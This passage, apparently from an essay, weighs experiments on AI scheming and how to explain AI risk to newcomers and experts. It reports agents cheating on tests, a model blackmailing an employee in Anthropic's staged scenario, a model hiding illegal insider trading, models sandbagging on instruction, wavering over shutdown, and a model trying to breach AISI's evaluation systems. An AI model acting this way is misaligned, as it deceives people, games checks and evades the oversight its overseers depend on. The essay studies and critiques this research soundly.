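| The instructions (Kouremetis) | 8.5% (strictest warning) | 33.0% (no warning) |
| What the agent saw on an earlier problem (Vaid) | 32% (no work by teammates) | 70% (a cheat that had been accepted) |
| The agent's neighbors in a network (Vaid) | 2% (none had cheated) | 44% (at least one had cheated) |

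A sentence like "AI agents cheat a third of the time" is therefore about as informative as "medicines work a third of the time". An engineer will want to know which agents the figure covers and what they had been told.

### Demonstrations as toy arguments

Some of the sharpest criticism of such experiments has come from within AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers thought they would soon be talking to animals. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that his longest "sentence" was a 16-sign plea for an orange.

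Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated several of these mistakes. One is relying on anecdotes. Many people have heard that GPT-4 deceived a human worker it had hired online. Fewer have heard that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for it. Ngo and colleagues cite the same story as an early sign that models know what they are, so even the careful technical version of the case rests partly on a weak anecdote. (They do say that prompts encouraged some of the behavior they list.)

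Another problem is that some experiments lack comparisons. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when told to, and the researchers warned governments that models can hide their abilities. The result is also consistent with models simply following instructions.

The most damaging criticism is that the scenarios are contrived. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model playing an office assistant discovered an employee's affair and used it to blackmail him. The scenario put the model under heavy pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal, as Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material. Summerfield and colleagues compare models in such experiments to an actor who plays a gangster, since the performance is little guide to what the actor will do at home.

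They also suggest replacing a frightening story with a dull one. Nobody is alarmed if a model wavers when you tell it to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. A model told both to finish its math problems and to shut down may be wavering in the same way. This is a good check on what an experiment measures, but someone who urgently needs to turn a system off won't care much whether a survival drive or confusing instructions kept it running.

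Loaded language makes this worse. Summerfield and colleagues counted 137 uses of the word "pretending" in one paper, although it isn't clear what pretending means for a system with no fixed identity.

They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They argue that one example isn't enough, even when the worst case is catastrophic, just as one wrong line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake, and only repetition tells you which. They concede that waiting for every possible comparison has a downside, because AI models, unlike the chimpanzees, are getting more capable every few months.

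Like Schelling's grid of neighborhoods, these experiments show only how something could happen, and some of the researchers have described them that way. "Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure" reports an experiment in which a model traded illegally on a tip and then hid that it had. The paper calls the result an existence proof and declines to say how likely such behavior is in practice. Problems arise when other people present such a result as a forecast.

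### What makes a demonstration credible

Several newer studies avoid these problems, at least in part. An engineer deciding whether to trust one could look for four things:

- **A baseline.** Betley and colleagues compared their model with the original and with others trained on different data. In some of Vaid's experiments, the only difference between groups was whether a label described a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected.
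- **A realistic setting.** Gray Swan's tasks resemble ordinary office and software work. The most realistic evidence comes from real users, and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of their reports. But nobody has verified these, and they include no count of the times when nothing went wrong. About 41% describe no real damage.
- **Reported failures.** If a team tries fifty scenarios and describes only the one where the model misbehaved, readers can't tell how unusual it was. Kouremetis reports that one of the 22 models didn't cheat in the condition without a warning, and that the warnings made four models cheat more.
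- **A stated limit.** AISI calls its rates lower bounds and uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, says its own figures on cheating show what its detection tool found, and are not an absolute claim about any model.

The instructions also matter, because a model that misbehaves may be doing what it thinks it was asked to do. In the insider-trading experiment, strongly discouraging the behavior brought it close to 0%, which suggests that the model had taken the original scenario as a hint. Kouremetis's results are much harder to explain as obedience, because the models had explicit orders not to cheat and eight of the 22 still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest version.

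None of these studies fully meets all four standards. Vaid's experiments involved 20,111 agents, but these were copies of only six models. In at least some of the experiments, the agents learned beforehand that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and an engineer could fairly say that this sounds like permission. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also keeps engineers from judging how realistic they are. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Its estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

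A flawed demonstration might make people distrust later ones. An engineer who learns how the blackmail scenario worked may assume that the next experiment is also a setup. Inoculation research offers some support for this. In some experiments, people who saw a few objections to their beliefs refuted also became more resistant to objections they hadn't seen. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with AI experiments.

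### Whether experts have changed their minds

In one study, machine learning researchers said they preferred technical material, but the study didn't measure their beliefs. The remaining evidence is first-person accounts, and the best-known ones are mostly about other topics.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that May that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He gave MIT Technology Review technical reasons for changing his mind. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and many copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns.

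Yoshua Bengio's account is similar. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. In a blog post that August, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work could do great harm.

Bengio took part in the 2019 Facebook debate about robots and off switches, so he knew that argument years before he began warning about AI risk. The main change in between was that AI became more capable. Neither Hinton nor Bengio describes a misalignment paper or a staged experiment as the turning point. Their accounts suggest that engineers may find the old arguments more pressing after seeing a surprisingly capable system, which would make the timing of an explanation as important as its style.

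The cases of Hinton and Bengio are weak evidence, though. They are well known because both men changed their minds, and people don't reliably remember what persuaded them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and remained unconvinced.

Steinhardt's account is the closest to what advocates hope for. An engineer by inclination, he had come to think by January 2022 that most of his colleagues underrate philosophical arguments. But changing his mind took years of reflection, discussion and watching the field develop, which is much more than one good explanation. Careful experiments can also move people the other way, as Terrace's did. He had hoped to take the chimpanzee Nim to Africa as an interpreter, but his own recordings ended that hope and much of the field's funding.

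### From a finding to a catastrophe

An expert can accept every experiment described here and still think catastrophe unlikely. Suppose an engineer breaks the risk into four steps, each assuming the ones before it. There is a 50% chance that training will often give very capable systems behavior their developers didn't intend, a 40% chance that this will include pursuing long-term goals, a 50% chance that such systems will seek power without anyone stopping them early, and a 50% chance that they will succeed. Then the risk is

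$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5\%.$$

Experiments like Betley's could raise the engineer's overall estimate to 10% at most, even if they made the first step certain. To reach 25%, the engineer would also have to raise the combined probability of the remaining steps from 10% to 25%. Field's academics seemed to have most of their doubts about those steps, specifically whether an AI could avoid being turned off.

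Press coverage tends to overlook this gap. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a claim that such cheating signals bigger trouble where the stakes are higher. Gray Swan's cheating rates alone don't establish that. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence. Faisal reports that models in that research that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. Even this finding is about how models behave and doesn't establish whether people could stop them.

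Evidence on that question is starting to appear, and people can read it either way. In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. An engineer who expects people to notice in time can point out that they did and that nothing was damaged, while a worried colleague can cite AISI's assessment that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

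## Can one explanation serve both newcomers and experts?

Ngo and colleagues take a whole paper to build their case from training methods. A speaker with two minutes on the radio can't use that case, and most listeners wouldn't know what gradient descent is. People who want to warn the world about AI therefore disagree about whom to write for.

### Four sentences for everyone

The online essay *KISS AI Safety*, named after the engineering motto "keep it simple, stupid", reduces the case that AI is dangerous to four sentences. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people. Nobody understands how these machines work. In tests so far, they have lied, cheated and manipulated people. Unless that changes, humans will either lose control of their future or die out.

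The essay recommends leaving out terms like "instrumental convergence" and using *The Terminator*, because everyone already knows the story of people losing control of a powerful machine. It reports that the pitch works even on non-technical people, but gives no figures.

The writer also thinks climate change is harder to explain, and bets that readers can't describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. One commenter tried, comparing the warming Earth to a sink with a partly blocked drain, where the water rises until it drains as fast as it comes in. Most newcomers would find this helpful, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who knows about the saturated band. Ångström, for example, could have objected that the drain already seemed completely blocked at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs.

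### Whose support matters

MIRI also put the public ahead of experts in its 2024 communications strategy. It wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, so it writes mainly for policymakers, the people who advise them and the public. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of AI experts or think it has to. It still wants to talk to very technical people, partly because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

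A MIRI staff member defended these priorities when Davis criticized Sabien's picture of many shapes. The staff member said that time is limited and that appeals to intuition can sway policymakers and the public, while skeptical experts are hard to persuade after years of debate.

Davis replied that someone who spends their time inventing allegories for a mass audience may never work out the explanation that would convince experts, whose support would help win a treaty. Davis also argued that policymakers will hear from optimistic researchers whose AI products visibly work, so an argument that implies today's training methods shouldn't work at all will lose.

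The second reply is stronger because it applies even if only policymakers matter. A minister who hears the four-sentence pitch will probably ask a scientific adviser about it, and the adviser may know that it exaggerates. Still, technical readers sometimes need a simple explanation too. Davis, a critic of such explanations, had given *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to two mathematics professors because there was only time to convey the danger.

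Experts also have different needs. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts, which is a reason to write for them, though a weak one. *which audience is most neglected in ai safety communications* argues that staff at the leading AI companies already know the arguments, and that competition and money keep them from acting. If so, another explanation would do little good there. The essay describes its ratings as judgment. Both claims could be true, since Field surveyed mostly academics.

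### What the Harvard figures would imply

The public event at Harvard gives a rough idea of what is at stake. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, while self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. If 90 such newcomers and 10 such experts attended the same talk, the average change would be

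$$\frac{90 \times 12 + 10 \times (-4)}{100} = +10.4 \text{ points.}$$

The experts' loss would cancel the newcomers' gain only if each expert counted as much as 27 newcomers, since $90 \times 12 = 27 \times 10 \times 4$. That weight is far too high if the goal is votes, but perhaps not if one of the experts advises a minister.

The expert figure depends on just two people who lowered their answers. If those two had not changed their answers, no weighting of experts and newcomers could cancel the newcomers' gain.

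Even if the figures are right, the average depends more on the mix of people in the audience than on the talk. With 10 newcomers and 90 experts, as at a technical conference, it would fall by 2.4 points. It would stay the same if three quarters of the audience were experts. For the original hundred people, preventing the experts' decline would raise the average only from 10.4 to 10.8. So a speaker at a public lecture has little reason to rewrite the talk for the few experts there, unless those experts have unusual influence or the talk is wrong.

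### Messages about jobs and children

Some campaigners would not mention extinction to the public at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

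Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of individual messages is probably fairly reliable. The ranking of themes is less reliable because each theme had only three messages. One story, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

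Trippenbach and colleagues measured how compelling people found the messages compared with each other, so one theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages made people more worried. They didn't compare anyone's beliefs before and after, so the result is no evidence of backfire.

The study also provides little evidence about engineers, because Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would get the public to sign petitions or contact a representative. In a separate survey of five countries, they identified a group who often work in technical roles and worry a lot about AI taking their own jobs, but nobody knows how that group would rank the 18 messages.

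A message about jobs doesn't explain AI risk to anyone, either. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that this anger might produce only age limits on chatbots. If the plan works, the public still won't have heard the case for AI risk, and an engineer who asks for it will still need an answer.

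### Rebuilding instead of shortening

A third position is that lay explanations fail because writers make them by cutting down expert ones. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (the title refers to Yudkowsky) describes three ways this goes wrong:

- The writer keeps a concept that only makes sense to people who already have it. One of Grace and Young's arguments packs so much about opaque AI systems into a single step that a newcomer would understand every word but not the sentence.
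- The writer keeps a distracting detail. A poster meant to contrast a chess program with general AI showed the general AI making a chess program. The essayist's partner concluded that general AI is AI that makes chess AI.
- The writer compresses until the text no longer sounds human. A version of the argument from smarter animals mentions an orangutan that "uses a stick to control juice".

The remedy is to start from what the reader knows and choose the few ideas they need. The essay suggests imagining how a reader would summarize the explanation afterwards. It rewrites the orangutan argument using chimpanzees, with examples of human dominance and the question of whether chimpanzees are better off because a smarter species exists.

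This is clearer, but one commenter objected that the evolution of apes provides roughly no evidence about AI, whichever ape the writer picks. Clearer prose doesn't resolve that objection, and it has limits with newcomers too. Another commenter, a drama teacher, guessed that only about 10 of the 100 people they regularly deal with would understand the rewritten examples given 20 seconds. The essayist hadn't tested the rewrites either.

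Newcomers and experts differ most in the objections they bring. Linch (2026) complains that introductions to AI risk spend too long fighting objections the reader has never heard of. Linch would ideally preempt these objections without the reader noticing, but admits to managing this for only some of them. Research on refutation seems to favor stating the objection and answering it instead. But whether that helps depends on how many readers already have the objection. Few newcomers will have wondered about inductive bias, while a machine learning researcher may think of it immediately, so a single text will either bore newcomers by discussing it or leave the researcher's objection unanswered.

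### Layers, labels and separate texts

One way to serve both newcomers and experts is to write a short version, label it as simplified, and link each premise to a technical defense of it. The table shows this approach applied to the four-sentence pitch.

| Sentence | What an expert might object | What the link could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are spending hundreds of billions on machines smarter than people | Very little | Spending figures and the companies' stated goals |
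| Nobody understands how these machines work | Engineers know exactly how they train them | What researchers can and can't learn from a network's parameters |
| They lie, cheat and manipulate | Gray Swan's cheating rates run from under 1% to over 60% | Results for many models, with the instructions each one received |
| If that stays true, we lose control or die | Cheating on a test is a long way from taking over | An argument that people couldn't stop such systems in time |

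The first three links would lead mostly to data, and the fourth to a disputed argument. Setting the sentences out this way makes it easy for an expert to find the one the conclusion depends on most.

MIRI has already built something similar. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their book contains the entire core argument, while online pages for each chapter answer common questions and add background. Readers aren't expected to read these pages from beginning to end. A review in Lawfare mentioned these extensive resources and still found the central thesis unproven. It listed three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. A second layer also can't fix a mistake in the first, and Davis's objection about the predictability of training was to a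 claim in the book itself.

The best test of a layered format comes from medicine. In *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) gave Kenyan health professionals evidence on three topics in newborn care. Each person received the three topics in three different formats, assigned at random, and 65 of them answered questions with the material in front of them.

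| Format | Correct answers | Clarity rating compared with the full review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review only | 70% | |
| Full review with a table of findings | 61% | −0.11 |
| Short summary, then a readable report, then the full review | 62% | +0.52 |

The professionals found the layered version clearer, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't understand the evidence any better. The share of correct answers was lower with the layered version, though that difference could easily be chance. A later review, *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, found only five trials in this area. *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats* reports that the review identified no best format.

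Feeling that something is clear can be a problem. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies. Those who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them than those who saw the technical versions. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Showing people a short video about such biases beforehand made no difference.

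Labels help somewhat. In *You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), students who read an easy text relied less on their own judgment if they had learned that the topic was complex. According to Salzmann and colleagues, warnings that fact-checkers disputed a text also made readers more skeptical, but those readers still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. Labeling a toy argument as such could therefore keep an engineer from assuming that the speaker has nothing better, but a newcomer might still come away too confident. In one earlier study that Salzmann and colleagues describe, the easiness effect appeared only when a text agreed with what readers already believed. If that holds for AI, simplifying an argument would make it more credible only to readers who are already worried.

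The other two designs have even less evidence behind them. Nobody has compared writing separate texts for newcomers and experts with writing one text for both. Experts may also read the text meant for newcomers, since engineers read newspapers and bestsellers too.

With little expense or preparation, a writer can test a draft on skeptical specialists by asking each to mark the first sentence they would reject and then summarize the argument in their own words. If a fifth of specialists would object to a particular sentence, the chance that at least one of ten does so is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. This should catch the worst mistakes, though nobody has measured whether explanations of AI risk tested this way persuade more experts.

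### Choosing arguments for truth or for effect

The dispute about audiences is partly about honesty. In a discussion of the 2022 ratings of introductions to AI safety, one commenter suggested starting researchers on uncontroversial material so that they would be more open to arguments about existential risk months later. Another was alarmed that people were choosing arguments by how persuasive they were rather than whether they were true. The first replied that everything would still be true, and that they would be happy for a skeptic to use the same method on them.

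That is a useful test, and Steinhardt's blog posts pass it. A comment on *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* does worse. It proposes warning people that AI will let dictators do without loyal subordinates. The commenter expects a self-improving AI to overthrow the dictator, but asks whether anyone needs to convince the public of that, since it is a hard sell. Although dictators with AI may be a real danger, a listener who later learned the speaker's real fear could reasonably feel manipulated. The same applies to someone who campaigns about jobs only because they fear extinction and never says so.

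MIRI rejects this approach. It complains in its strategy that many people at other organizations agree with it in private but give a watered-down message in public. Sabien says he would never use a claim he knows is false to lead people to a true belief, unless he first told them it was false. His essay didn't break this rule, because he believed what he wrote about the shapes.

Davis replied that avoiding false statements isn't enough, because a writer can also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. Every short explanation leaves things out, but an omission is a fault only if the missing fact would change what the listener concludes. Leaving out the formula for gradient descent is harmless, but a writer who knows about inductive bias and omits it misleads listeners, because they will then take a count of possible AIs as an estimate of the danger. Telling listeners that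 a simplification is false isn't a complete solution either, if Spiro and colleagues are right that students remember an analogy and forget the warning that came with it.

So a writer shouldn't use a simplification they know is misleading, even if the audience will never notice. An accurate alternative is often just as short. In the four-sentence pitch, "the evidence so far says that they lie, cheat and manipulate" could become "In tests, some of them cheat often and others hardly ever." The second sentence is less frightening, which may be why people prefer the first.
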